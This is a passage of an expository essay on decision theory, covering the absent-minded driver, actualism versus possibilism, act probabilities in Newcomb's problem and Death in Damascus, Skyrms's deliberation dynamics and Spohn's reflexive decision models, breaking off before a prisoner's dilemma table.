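The driver's expected payoff is highest at $p=2/3$, where it is 4/3. Even a fair coin gives him 1.25. The farmer in the game against nature drew lots to hedge against the weather, whereas the driver randomises because he wants to continue at one junction and exit at the other but cannot give himself different instructions for the two. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising along the way can beat every fixed plan only when an agent may pass, in turn, two or more points that she cannot tell apart.

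Now he comes to a junction. To see what he should believe, imagine 300 such trips. He reaches the first junction on all of them and the second on 200, which makes 500 arrivals, 300 of them at the first junction. So he gives the first junction a probability of 3/5. Suppose he now reconsiders and picks a new probability $p$ of continuing, to apply here and at any later junction. If he is at the first junction, his prospects are $4p-3p^2$. If he is at the second, they are $4(1-p)+p=4-3p$. He therefore maximises

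$$\tfrac35\,(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25\,(4-3p),$$

which gives $p=1/3$. This seems to be worth 1.8, against 1.6 if he stays with 2/3. Yet a driver who continued with probability 1/3 on every trip would average only $V(1/3)=1$, less than the 4/3 he started with.

The apparent gain of 0.2 has two parts. If he is at the first junction, switching lowers his expected payoff by 1/3, from 4/3 to 1. If he is at the second, switching raises it by 1, from 2 to 3. Weighting these changes by 3/5 and 2/5 gives $-0.2+0.4$. But the gain of 1 occurs only on trips where he kept to the plan at the first junction and abandons it at the second. If he reasons the same way at both, he will already have switched at the first, so there are no such trips. The calculation would be right for a driver who had a single unexpected chance to reconsider, at one arrival picked at random from many.

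Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that the two conflict. In their view he can decide only what to do at the junction where he is, and has to take his behaviour at the other junction as given. Let that behaviour be the planned 2/3. If he exits, he expects

$$\tfrac35\cdot 0+\tfrac25\cdot 4=\tfrac85.$$

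If he continues, he may still have a junction ahead of him, where he will exit with probability 1/3, or he may be on his way to the motel. So he expects

$$\tfrac35\left(\tfrac13\cdot 4+\tfrac23\cdot 1\right)+\tfrac25\cdot 1=\tfrac85.$$

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. With any other probability, he would have one. If he planned to continue more than two-thirds of the time, exiting would look better at the junction, and if he planned to continue less often, continuing would look better.

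Piccione and Rubinstein had worked out this reading themselves and proved that it always supports a plan that was best at the outset, but they doubted that it was the only reasonable one. In their reply to the discussion, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should believe that changing his mind now tells him nothing about the other junction, where he will face the same circumstances. They also describe a version in which he does control both junctions. A computer program sets his probability of continuing, and at each junction he can either keep it or replace it with another that will run from then on. If he assumes that he kept the program at any earlier junction, he has a reason to replace the one that continues with probability 2/3. The only program that he never has a reason to replace continues with probability 4/9. It gives him an average of about 1.19,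 compared with 4/3 for the program that continues with probability 2/3.

Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) removes the question by replacing the driver with two agents who have the same interests, do not control each other, and do not know which of them will act first. If both have to behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this game also has a solution in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. That solution yields an average payoff of 2, which the original driver cannot get.

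Under any of these readings, it remains odd that the driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 8/5 at a junction, although he was certain all along that he would reach one. He would sell the trip for 1.4 before setting out but refuse the same offer at a junction. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, find the same kind of shift for someone who makes no decisions. Her car leaves the highway with probability ½ at each of two junctions it reaches. Before the trip, the chance that it will leave at the first is ½. When she sees a junction and cannot tell which it is, she gives the first a probability of 2/3, by the same counting of arrivals as before, and the chance that the car leaves at the first falls to 1/3. The shift comes from counting a trip twice when it reaches both junctions, so it would occur even if the driver could not change his plan.

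### Fixed facts or present control

The driver's problem and the evening at the pub both depend on whether an agent should treat its other choices as fixed or as under its control now. Aumann and colleagues treat them as fixed, and so does the sophisticated agent. Treating the choice at the other junction as fixed lets the driver keep the best plan, but the woman ends up 30 worse off by her own afternoon values when she treats her choice at ten o'clock as fixed.

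It can also protect a bad plan. Suppose someone parks in one of two garages every morning and cannot remember in the evening which one she used. Finding her car in the east garage, which is close to her office, is worth 3, finding it in the west garage is worth 1, and going to the wrong garage is worth 0. If she always uses the west garage, each of her choices is right given the other, because she should park where she will look and look where she parked. She can switch to the better plan of using the east garage only by changing both choices together. Piccione and Rubinstein use an example with this structure to show that a plan can pass every check on a single choice and still not be the best one.

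Moral philosophers have argued about the same question through an example that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best outcome, worth say 10, is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone less suitable will write the review, which is worth 6. If he accepts and never writes it, the outcome is worth 0. He is able to write it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never finish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, the dispute over such cases is about whether facts about what an agent would freely do affect what she is obliged to do.

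According to actualism, an option's value is the value of what would in fact happen if the agent took it. Accepting would lead to no review, so it is worth 0, and Procrastinate ought to decline. According to possibilism, an option's value is that of the best outcome the agent could still reach after taking it, so accepting is worth 10, and he ought to accept. Jennie Louise applies the two views to someone who wonders whether to commit herself to a life of sacrifice. For a possibilist, the commitment is as good as the best she could make of it, while for an actualist its value depends on how long she would actually keep it up.

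Possibilists can say that only Procrastinate's own choices would keep him from writing the review. If his habit of putting things off released him from the duty to accept, people could escape obligations by being unreliable. Actualists can point out that if he accepted, the author would wait for a review that never appeared. A colleague who knew Procrastinate well would advise him to decline. Possibilists may agree with that advice and still deny that he ought to decline. The colleague cannot write the review for him and has to treat his laziness as fixed, but Procrastinate does not.

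Actualism has an awkward consequence of its own, which Jackson and Pargetter discuss in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009). If the options are accepting and declining, an agent who would not write if he accepted ought to decline. But if one of the options is to accept and then write, that is the best of all, and he ought to do it. He cannot do both. Jackson and Pargetter answer that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he would not write if he accepted, and that was his only reason to decline. He therefore ought to decline only as long as he is disposed not to write if he accepts.

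They also separate how to value an option from which options to compare. In another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they say that the right set of options depends on what one wants to know. Whether Procrastinate should say yes to the editor is a question about an answer he has to give today, but whether he should say yes and write is a question about several weeks of his life, which he may be unable to settle today.

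An actualist would agree with a sophisticated planner that the woman invited to the pub should stay at home. Possibilism is less similar to resolute choice than it seems, because a resolute agent goes to the pub and leaves at ten, whereas a possibilist would tell the woman to go even if she is certain to stay until closing time. Following possibilist advice can therefore lead to the worst of the three evenings, as naive choice does, except that she foresees the outcome.

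Hansson's woman with the gym card did not know how much control she had over her later visits, and Procrastinate may be just as unsure about his writing. If deciding now to write would guarantee the review, an actualist will also tell him to accept, because it is then no longer true that he would not write. But he may think that a firm decision would raise his chance of finishing only from one in ten to one in two. With the values above, accepting is then worth 5 and declining is still worth 6. To calculate this, he needs a probability for his own later act that depends on what he decides now.

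## Whether an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts, 1969 to 2020

Professor Procrastinate needs a probability for something he will do in a few weeks. It is less clear whether he can assign one to his answer to the editor while he is still deciding. Decision theorists have disagreed about this since the 1970s. The question makes little practical difference when nothing in the world depends on what the agent is likely to choose, but it can matter a great deal when somebody has predicted the choice. Robert Nozick published the best-known problem of this kind in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb.

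### Newcomb's problem

An agent sees a transparent box holding \$1,000 and an opaque box holding either \$1 million or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed what she will do. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
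|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. Evidential decision theory weights each state by its probability given that the agent performs the act. If she takes only the opaque box, that is a strong sign that the million is there, so the two acts are worth

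$$0.9\cdot 1{,}000{,}000=900{,}000\quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\cdot 1{,}001{,}000+0.9\cdot 1{,}000=101{,}000.$$

The evidential recommendation is to take one box, and it would stay the same for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

Causal decision theory counts only what the act can bring about. The predictor has already acted, so the probability $m$ that the million is in the box must be the same in both calculations. Taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,m$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,m+1{,}000$, so taking both is better by \$1,000 whatever $m$ is. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, point out that this verdict depends on the causal facts being as they seem. If declining the \$1,000 caused the predictor to have put the million there, causal decision theory would also recommend taking one box.

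People who take one box can point out that nearly all of them are rich. People who take both answer that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever he saw. The two sides disagree about whether an act's value includes the good outcomes it is evidence for or only those it causes.

Neither calculation used a probability for the agent's own choice, but one can be derived from the probability that the million is there. If she takes one box with probability $x$, the million is there with probability $m=0.9x+0.1(1-x)=0.1+0.8x$. An agent who puts $m$ at 0.26 therefore also puts $x$ at 0.2, even if she did not intend to assign a probability to her own choice.

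### Spohn's principle and Levi's thesis

In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing among. (He accepted taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for many years and later defended taking one.) Marion Ledwig calls this the no-probabilities-for-acts principle. Her wording, quoted in the forum post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, also excludes probabilities that are only implicit in a model. This makes the principle much more restrictive, because an agent who has a probability for any event correlated with her choice can use it to infer a probability for the choice, as with $m$ above.

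Spohn's first argument was that such probabilities have no use. An agent needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like the result. She then picks the act she likes best, however likely she was to pick it. Spohn acknowledged that people say things like "I am very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter", but he took the speaker to mean that a situation in which shorts would be the best choice, such as a heatwave or an offer of a thousand marks, is unlikely to arise. He thought the remark was out of place once the speaker has to decide whether to put the shorts on.

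His second argument concerns bets. A traditional way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. If that price is 90 for a bet that pays 200, her probability is 0.45, and only the ratio of price to prize matters. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) gives a numerical example of what goes wrong with a bet on one's own act. Suppose a diner values white wine at 10 and red at 6, and is offered one of two bets that she will order red.

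| | Bet costs 10, pays 15 | Bet costs 4, pays 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet and order red | 11 | 8 |
| Bet and order white | 0 | 6 |
| No bet, order red | 6 | 6 |
| No bet, order white | 10 | 10 |

In both columns, the price of the bet is two thirds of the prize. She should take the first bet and order red, because a net gain of 5 makes up for the worse wine. She should refuse the second and order white, because a net gain of 2 does not. The table does not include the probability that she will order red. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, make the same point about the theory of Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 defined degrees of belief by the gambles an agent prefers. In that theory, a bet on one's present act is just an extra reward for performing it.

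Isaac Levi went further and coined the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) starts from an agent who prefers $a$ to $b$ and can also bet that she will do $a$. She would pay any price up to the full prize, since she can buy the bet, do $a$ and collect. If her betting rate measures her probability, she is certain she will do $a$. But Levi holds that an act she is certain not to perform is no longer an option for her, so $a$ is the only option left and a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. He concludes that an agent who wants such a theory to be useful while she deliberates should have no probabilities for her options. He doesn't claim that having them is contradictory, provided she never uses them to calculate expected payoffs, but he thinks they would then be useless.

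Levi restricts the thesis to the present choice. In the afternoon, the woman with the invitation to the pub can assign a probability to staying until closing time, but she cannot do so at ten o'clock, when she makes the choice. Because she can only forecast that choice in the afternoon, not make it, a complete plan for the evening is not among her options then. Levi therefore denies that a series of choices is equivalent to a single choice among plans.

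He also denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. The predictor's reputation, as he understands it, concerns how often people do what the predictor expected, whereas the evidential calculation needs the probability of each prediction given the act. To get the second from the first, the agent has to judge how likely it is that the predictor expected her to take one box. Suppose people do what the predictor expected 90 per cent of the time. If she says one half, the probability that the predictor expected her act, given that act, is also 90 per cent. If she says one tenth, taking one box gives only an even chance of the million. Either answer commits her to a probability of taking one box, 0.5 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

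### The replies

Rabinowicz rejects the step from betting rates to probabilities. He first notes that Spohn's diner takes the bet on red only if she is confident that she will order red, and a deliberating agent is not supposed to be certain of what she will choose. But the argument needs only that the offer makes red more likely, because then her response cannot be used to measure how likely red was before the offer. Rabinowicz replies that this version would also rule out probabilities for what she orders at dinner next week, since a bet placed today can change that order too.

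A defender could say that we can imagine her betting on next week's dinner and forgetting the bet at once, whereas she has no time to forget a bet on tonight's order. Rabinowicz accepts this, and accepts that nobody therefore has a betting rate for a present act. But he concludes that an agent can have a degree of belief about a present act without having a betting rate for it.

Rabinowicz's reply to Levi is about combined acts. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he is not sure that he will change lanes. Likewise, an agent who is willing to do $a$ and bet on it may not be willing to make the bet by itself. Levi answers that the combination is by assumption one of the agent's options, so she can have no doubt that she will carry out both parts if she chooses it. That seems right about the problem Levi describes.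 But the price she will pay for the bet then reflects her control over the outcome and no longer measures any uncertainty about it, which is close to Rabinowicz's point.

Rabinowicz also found an arrangement that would measure an agent's probability for her own act, provided she follows the maximin rule and judges options by their worst case. She agrees to trade a bet on the act with prize $S$ at price $C$, without knowing whether she will have to buy or sell it. If her probability for the act is $p$, buying is worth $pS-C$ and selling is worth $C-pS$. One of these is negative unless $C=pS$, so she accepts only at that price. With a prize of 10 and a probability of 0.7, she accepts only at 7. The agreement gives her no new motive to act either way. Rabinowicz admits that this works only in theory, because the slightest hint about whether she will buy or sell would supply a motive.

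Hájek rejects the same identification of probabilities with betting rates, along with several other steps in Levi's argument. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016), he says he is almost sure that he will fall asleep tonight. An offer of a million dollars if he does would keep him awake, but that wouldn't show that he had no probability before the offer. Against Levi, he argues that a rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is certain, she may still have to work out which act is rational, and until she does, every option remains possible for her. He also argues that being certain she will order red wine does not make her unable to order white.

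Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, give a further reason to doubt that agents know what is rational for them, which is that people are not fully certain of their own probabilities or preferences. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine Jane, who gives rain a probability of one half but is only half sure that she does. Somebody offers her a bet that wins her \$2 if her probability for rain is not one half and loses her \$1 if it is. She values the bet at 50 cents, so she takes it, and she is bound to lose because her probability is one half. Jane does not choose her probability for rain, so bets about oneself can go wrong even when deliberation plays no part.

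Hájek's positive argument for these probabilities is that banning them leaves odd gaps. Suppose a woman is weighing offers from two universities when one dean raises the salary by \$10,000. Surely she is now more likely to go there, although she is still deliberating. In another example, a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq believes that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. If he can have no probability for picking Iraq, he can have none for his wife's worrying. He may have had both probabilities before he began to deliberate, and he would have to lose them without learning anything.

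In a 2002 paper, the philosopher James Joyce argues that a probability can be coherent even if no wager can measure it. He also rejects Spohn's claim that act probabilities have no role. He thinks they help explain how a decision causes an act, though they do not justify it. As the agent comes to see one option as better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and this confidence helps bring about that decision. She may therefore set aside evidence of what people like her usually do. Joyce later called this freedom evidential autonomy and limited it to the act under deliberation. It would let Hansson's woman ignore beginners' failure rate when deciding whether to go to the gym today, but not when deciding whether to buy an annual gym card.

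Liu and Price accept the betting argument within Ramsey's theory but reject the assumption that it settles the matter for every notion of belief. They describe an agent whose phone tracks his habits and assigns probabilities to what he is about to do. He has act probabilities only if we count the phone's probabilities as his. They consider the dispute between Joyce and Levi largely verbal, because what Joyce calls a self-fulfilling belief is what Ramsey would have called an intention. Both sides agree that a deliberating agent learns what she will do by deciding, not by observing herself. Liu and Price trace this to what Richard Moran calls transparency. A person asked whether she believes it is raining thinks about the weather, not about her state of mind. In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), they argue against Hájek that what is right in Levi's thesis is a special case of transparency.

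The same pattern is easiest to see when prediction and decision agree. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, observes that the literature focuses on unhappy cases such as Procrastinate's. The paper turns to people who predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. For example, someone who says that she will be at her sister's wedding is probably not basing this on how often she has attended past events.

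Calling the dispute verbal still leaves open whether an agent's calculation of what to do may take her leaning towards an act as an input, whatever we call that leaning. Joyce thinks it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". In Newcomb's problem the causal calculation does not need the leaning, since taking both boxes is better by \$1,000 for every $x$, but in other problems the answer depends on the leaning.

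### What act probabilities are for

Rabinowicz suggests a modest use for such probabilities, which is that an agent can save effort by not thinking hard about an unattractive option she is unlikely to choose. Other proposed uses belong to game theory. Robert Aumann's 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium, in which players act on related signals, gives every player a probability for each combination of everyone's acts, including her own. Rabinowicz thinks that much of game theory could rely on weaker assumptions, because a player can usually reason from the assumption that the others are rational, without assuming it of herself.

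Evidential decision theory seems to need act probabilities too, since textbooks define the probability of a state given an act as a ratio whose denominator is the probability of the act. Hájek and Rabinowicz both suggest avoiding this by treating the conditional probability as basic. A person can then know how likely a storm is if she sails, even if she assigns no probability to sailing.

Causal decision theory has a stronger need for probabilities of acts, because it uses the same probability for each state when evaluating every act. If the state is somebody's prediction of what the agent will do, that probability depends on how likely she thinks she is to perform each act.

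### Ratifiable acts and Death in Damascus

In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Richard Jeffrey, whose own theory was evidential, defined a ratifiable act as one that still looks best once the agent is certain that she will perform it. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem she has settled on taking only the opaque box. She now gives the million a probability of 0.9. With that probability held fixed, taking one box is worth \$900,000 and taking both is worth \$901,000, so taking one box is not ratifiable. If she has settled on taking both, the probability is 0.1, and taking both is worth \$101,000 against \$100,000 for one, so taking both is ratifiable. An evidential theorist who uses this test can therefore agree with causal decision theorists that the agent should take both boxes.

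In some problems, no act passes. In an example Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already foreseen where the man will be and written down the place. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 1 from either value.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
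|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If he is certain that he will go to Aleppo, he is certain that Death is waiting there, and staying looks better by 11. If he is certain that he will stay, going looks better by 9. An evidential agent has no trouble. Staying means dying for free, going means dying after an expensive journey, and 0 is better than −1. A causal agent has to say how likely it is that Death is in Aleppo, and because Death foresees the choice, this equals the probability $a$ that the man himself will go. So

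$$U(\text{Aleppo})=10(1-a)-1=9-10a,\qquad U(\text{Damascus})=10a.$$

Aleppo and Damascus are each worth 4.5 when $a=0.45$. Aleppo looks better if $a$ is lower, and Damascus if it is higher. An agent who is not allowed to assign a value to $a$ cannot make this comparison.

### Deliberation as a process

Since Pascal, theorists of rational choice have mostly studied how means serve ends. Huttegger (2023) remarks in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that they have paid little attention to deliberation as a process of thinking things through. The main exception is Brian Skyrms's *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), in which an agent begins undecided, with a probability for each option, and then repeats the same steps.

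She first calculates the expected payoff $U(A)$ of every option, using her current probabilities. Next she averages these payoffs, weighting each by the probability of the option, which gives the value of her present state of indecision. Any option that is worth more than this average has an advantage $c(A)$ equal to the difference, and all other options have an advantage of zero. She then revises her probabilities by a rule such as

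$$p_{\text{new}}(A)=\frac{k\,p(A)+c(A)}{k+\sum_{B}c(B)},$$

where a larger $k$ makes her more cautious. The revised probabilities are new information about what she will do, so she calculates again.

For the man in Damascus, let $k=10$ and let him start with a probability of 0.2 for Aleppo.

| Step | Probability of Aleppo | Payoff of Aleppo | Payoff of Damascus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
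| 2 | 0.429 | 4.71 | 4.29 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 0.442 | 4.58 | 4.42 | 4.49 |
| 4 | 0.447 | 4.53 | 4.47 | 4.50 |

His probability of going settles at 0.45. If he revises his probabilities faster, it may not settle. With $k=1$, it jumps from 0.2 to 0.84, falls to 0.11, rises to 0.87 and continues to swing. Rabinowicz takes this kind of instability as evidence that act probabilities are useful, since we could hardly describe what is happening to the man without them. In Newcomb's problem, however, the causal version of the process always moves towards taking both boxes, from any starting point short of certainty.

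Liu and Price add that even Ramsey could accept much of this. At the end of each step the agent has partly formed an intention, and she can have beliefs about an intention she has already formed. On their reading, the ban would apply only within a step, when she revises her leaning.

The process also connects decision theory with games. Suppose two players deliberate in this way, and each knows the other's starting probabilities and rule, so each can follow the other's progress. Their probabilities stop changing only when no option has an advantage. If one did, some other option with positive probability would be worth less than the average, and its probability would still be shrinking. So when the probabilities stop changing, every act to which a player gives positive probability is a best reply to the other's probabilities, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Skyrms can therefore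 derive equilibrium from the rule of maximising expected payoff, whereas game theorists had introduced equilibrium as a separate idea. The probabilities are what the players believe about each other, so neither player has to choose at random.

The players' starting probabilities can decide which equilibrium they reach. Suppose two friends want to meet and must choose between a north café and a south café. If both start with a probability of 0.6 of going north, the north café looks better to each, so their probabilities of going there rise until they meet there. If both start at 0.4, they meet at the south café. If both start at exactly 0.5, neither has a reason to change, but any small shared shift toward one café will lead them both to it. Hájek reports that Skyrms used such models to study how conventions emerge, and that different kinds of stability correspond to different equilibrium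 concepts.

### When deliberation stops short of a decision

Unlike the friends, the man in Damascus does not know where to go once he has finished deliberating. Frank Arntzenius, who built a decision theory on Skyrms's idea in 2008, understands a mixed decision as simply having certain probabilities for one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. Hájek notes that these probabilities may be nowhere near 0 or 1. But if the man ends with a 45 per cent probability of going to Aleppo, he must still either go or stay. At that point he has equal reason to do each, and starting to pack would give him a reason to stay.

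One could say that he may now do either, because each act is worth 4.5. Many people would find that answer hard to accept, because it ignores the cost of the journey. If going to Aleppo cost 8 instead of 1, his deliberation would settle at a probability of 0.1 that he goes, and he would again be indifferent between going and staying. The higher cost would make him think he is less likely to go, but it would not give him a reason to stay once he had finished deliberating.

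The man might let a weighted coin decide. This does not help if Death foresees how the coin will land. If Death knows only the odds, the man's prospects depend on how Death uses them. In a game where both move at the same time and Death gains equally from a meeting in either city, Death goes to Aleppo with probability 0.45 at equilibrium. The man goes there with probability 0.5, because he must now keep Death indifferent between the cities. So the probabilities a person settles on when deliberating about a predictor need not be the ones he would use at equilibrium against an opponent.

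The figure of 4.5 also does not match how such men would fare on average. Death is always in the city the man chooses, so if 45 in every 100 went to Aleppo and 55 stayed, all of them would die and their average would be −0.45. If all of them stayed, the average would be 0. A causal theorist can reply that Death's destination is already settled when the man chooses, so these averages show what each choice indicates, not what it causes, just like the wealth of people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. This reply is harder to maintain for an agent that faces the problem repeatedly, as a learner in a Newcomb-like environment does, because the averages then describe its own past results.

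## Spohn's reflexive decision models, 1999 to 2025

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that even a causal decision theorist should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists usually explain why one-boxers end up richer by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality and a rational agent can do nothing about it. Spohn writes that he was convinced of this answer from 1976 onwards but later came to find it self-pitying. The usual models include what an agent does and what happens in the world, but not the state of mind that leads her to act. Spohn argues that this state of mind can have other effects besides the act.

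### Actions, occurrences and decisions

Spohn draws a decision problem as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. An action variable stands for something the agent controls directly, such as whether she drinks from a glass. An occurrence variable stands for anything else that may happen, which she can influence at most indirectly. A reflexive decision model adds decision variables. Each value of a decision variable is a whole decision situation, which consists of the agent's beliefs and desires at a certain time and the intention she forms from them. In the graph, every action has exactly one direct cause, which is a decision.

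Spohn's example of lost glasses shows why planning needs this addition. The best plan would be to look in the office if the glasses are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge. Nobody can follow that plan, because an agent can make her act depend only on what she knows when she acts. According to Spohn, she always knows her own decision situation. A plan she can carry out therefore specifies what she will do in each decision situation she may face.

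Predicting and deciding then become hard to separate. Someone who predicts that she will drive on the right tomorrow relies on her future good sense, and Spohn compares this to forming a conditional intention. If she predicts that she will not hike through a gorge because she would panic, the behaviour is outside her rational control, and he treats it as an occurrence. He admits that real cases are less clear-cut.

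Such predictions seem to violate Spohn's 1977 principle, which keeps probabilities for acts out of a decision model. He now applies the principle only to the act under deliberation. The full reflexive model gives the agent a probability for everything, including her own acts. But she chooses with a smaller model, which Spohn obtains by removing her present decision variable and the probabilities that follow from it.

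He removes the variable in two steps. He first connects the causes of the decision directly to its effects, and draws an arrow from the action to every other effect of the decision. He then deletes every arrow that ends at the action, because the agent is about to set the action herself. If $D^*$ is the decision, $D$ the action and $C$ some other effect of the decision, then

$$D\leftarrow D^*\rightarrow C\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad D\rightarrow C.$$

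The new arrow means that the action and $C$ have a common cause which the smaller model no longer contains, not that the action causes $C$.

### The toxin puzzle

In a puzzle Gregory Kavka published in 1983, a scientist offers an agent 10,000 dollars if, by midnight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks whether she has the intention, and the reward depends only on the scan, so she can collect it without drinking.

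Suppose she would pay 500 dollars to avoid the sickness and that the scanner is right 95 per cent of the time. Let $r$ be her probability at noon that the scan found the intention.

| | Value if she decides at noon | Value if she decides before midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | $10{,}000\,r-500$ | $0.95\cdot 10{,}000-500=9{,}000$ |
| Do not drink | $10{,}000\,r$ | $0.05\cdot 10{,}000=500$ |

If she leaves the decision until noon, it comes too late to affect the scan. Not drinking is then better by 500 dollars, whatever $r$ is. She can foresee this the evening before, so she cannot intend to drink, and she will get the money only if the scanner makes a mistake.

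If she decides before midnight, her decision is a cause of both the scan's result and what she does at noon. Removing the decision variable leaves an arrow from drinking to the scan, so the probability of the reward now differs between the two acts. She should decide to drink. At noon she empties the glass without further thought, or at least tries to, since she may gag.

For Spohn, being decided includes the intention not to reconsider and excludes even the thought that one might. An agent who expects to decide again about the same act has not yet decided, so her model can contain only one decision about it. An outside observer may still see someone decide twice. Spohn mentions a fiancée who firmly intends to marry and, two weeks later, just as firmly intends not to. He accepts that her first intention was real. The outline of his project at the University of Konstanz also treats whether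 to commit early or late as a question for the agent to decide. In the table, an early decision to drink is worth 9,000 dollars and waiting until noon is worth about 500.

### One box for a causal reason

Spohn applies the same step to Newcomb's problem. He supposes that the agent's decision causes both her choice of boxes and the prediction. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, each decision has the same value as the corresponding act in evidential decision theory, so she should decide to take one box. In Spohn's model, however, these values come from ordinary causes that act forwards in time.

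To show that he has not simply adopted the evidential theory, he compares three stories about smoking:

| | What causes lung cancer | Spohn's advice to someone who wants to smoke |
|---|---|---|
| The true story | Smoking | Do not smoke |
| The smoker's gene | A gene that also causes the desire to smoke | Smoke |
| The harmful desire | The desire to smoke, by a route that does not involve smoking | Do not have the desire, and so do not smoke |

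In the story of the gene, smoking is evidence of cancer, but neither smoking nor wanting to smoke contributes to it. Spohn ignores such evidence, as other causal theorists do. He counts a correlation between an act and another event only when the decision causes both. In the story of the harmful desire, he assumes that a rational person's desires adjust once she knows what they cause. This story supports his view less well than the toxin puzzle does, because people can often form an intention when they have a reason to, but it is much harder to stop wanting a cigarette.

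The argument also depends on how Spohn removes the decision variable. His general rule for removing a common cause from a causal graph is to draw a new arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. The prediction comes before the choice of boxes, so under this rule the arrow would run from the prediction to the choice, and his second step would delete it. If the prediction came afterwards, the arrow would run the other way and remain. Spohn thinks that timing should make no difference, because the decision is a common cause in either case, so he always draws the arrow from the action to the prediction. But a critic can agree that timing should make no difference and delete the arrow in both cases, which leads back to taking both boxes.

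### Decided before deliberating

The philosopher Ellery Eells had already put decisions into the graph in 1982, and he concluded that the agent should take both boxes. He reasoned that if neither the prediction nor the behaviour causes the other, some third factor $X$ must cause both. Write $P$ for the prediction, $B^*$ for the decision and $B$ for the choice of boxes. The two graphs are

$$\text{Eells: } P\leftarrow X\rightarrow B^*\rightarrow B\qquad\qquad\text{Spohn: } P\leftarrow B^*\rightarrow B.$$

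Eells holds that $X$ can affect the choice only through the decision, so an agent who knows her decision learns nothing more about $X$ or the prediction from what she then does. Taking both boxes is therefore better by \$1,000, as in the story of the smoker's gene.

Spohn adopts Eells's assumption that an agent knows her present decision situation, which creates a difficulty for his graph. Once she is certain that she has decided to take one box, the million has a probability of 0.9 whatever she does next, so taking both boxes is again better by \$1,000. Spohn avoids this by removing both the decision variable and her certainty about it before she compares the acts. That seems right if she will automatically carry out whatever she decides, but not if she can reconsider in front of the boxes.

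His graph also requires the agent to decide before the prediction, although she may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn replies that she starts to deliberate at that point but may discover that she was committed to one box all along. He thinks people can be committed to choices they have never considered, just as they can believe things they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. If so, the predictor could have noticed how consistently rational she is. Spohn concedes that this sounds strange and "may be the weak part" of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only weak part and that it does not affect the toxin puzzle, where the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision.

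The comparison with beliefs makes it plausible that unexamined commitments exist. The theory's advice is less clear for someone who deliberates and discovers that she was committed to taking both boxes. The predictor has already responded to that commitment, so changing her mind would get her a million only if he had made a mistake.

Another objection, which also applies to the toxin puzzle, is that nobody can make a decision in advance. A participant in an online discussion of reflexive decision theory that Kennaway started argues that the agent still has to decide at noon whether to follow through, and that her earlier commitment is only one influence on that choice, like advice from a friend. The participant adds that people who swear to do the dishes tomorrow often don't. Others reply that people also carry out plans they no longer feel like carrying out, and that a computer program can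 store a decision and look it up later. Spohn similarly points out that people go to bed with a plan and simply execute it the next morning.

These replies show that an agent can keep to an earlier decision, but the objection is also about whether it has any reason to. Most plans for the morning still look sensible when morning comes, whereas drinking the toxin brings no benefit once the scan is over. This is the dispute about resolute choice again. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn (2003) acknowledges McClennen's strong influence and hopes to show that resolute choice is part of his own extension of decision theory.

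### Dependency equilibria

Spohn extends the argument from a predictor to a second agent who is also making a decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

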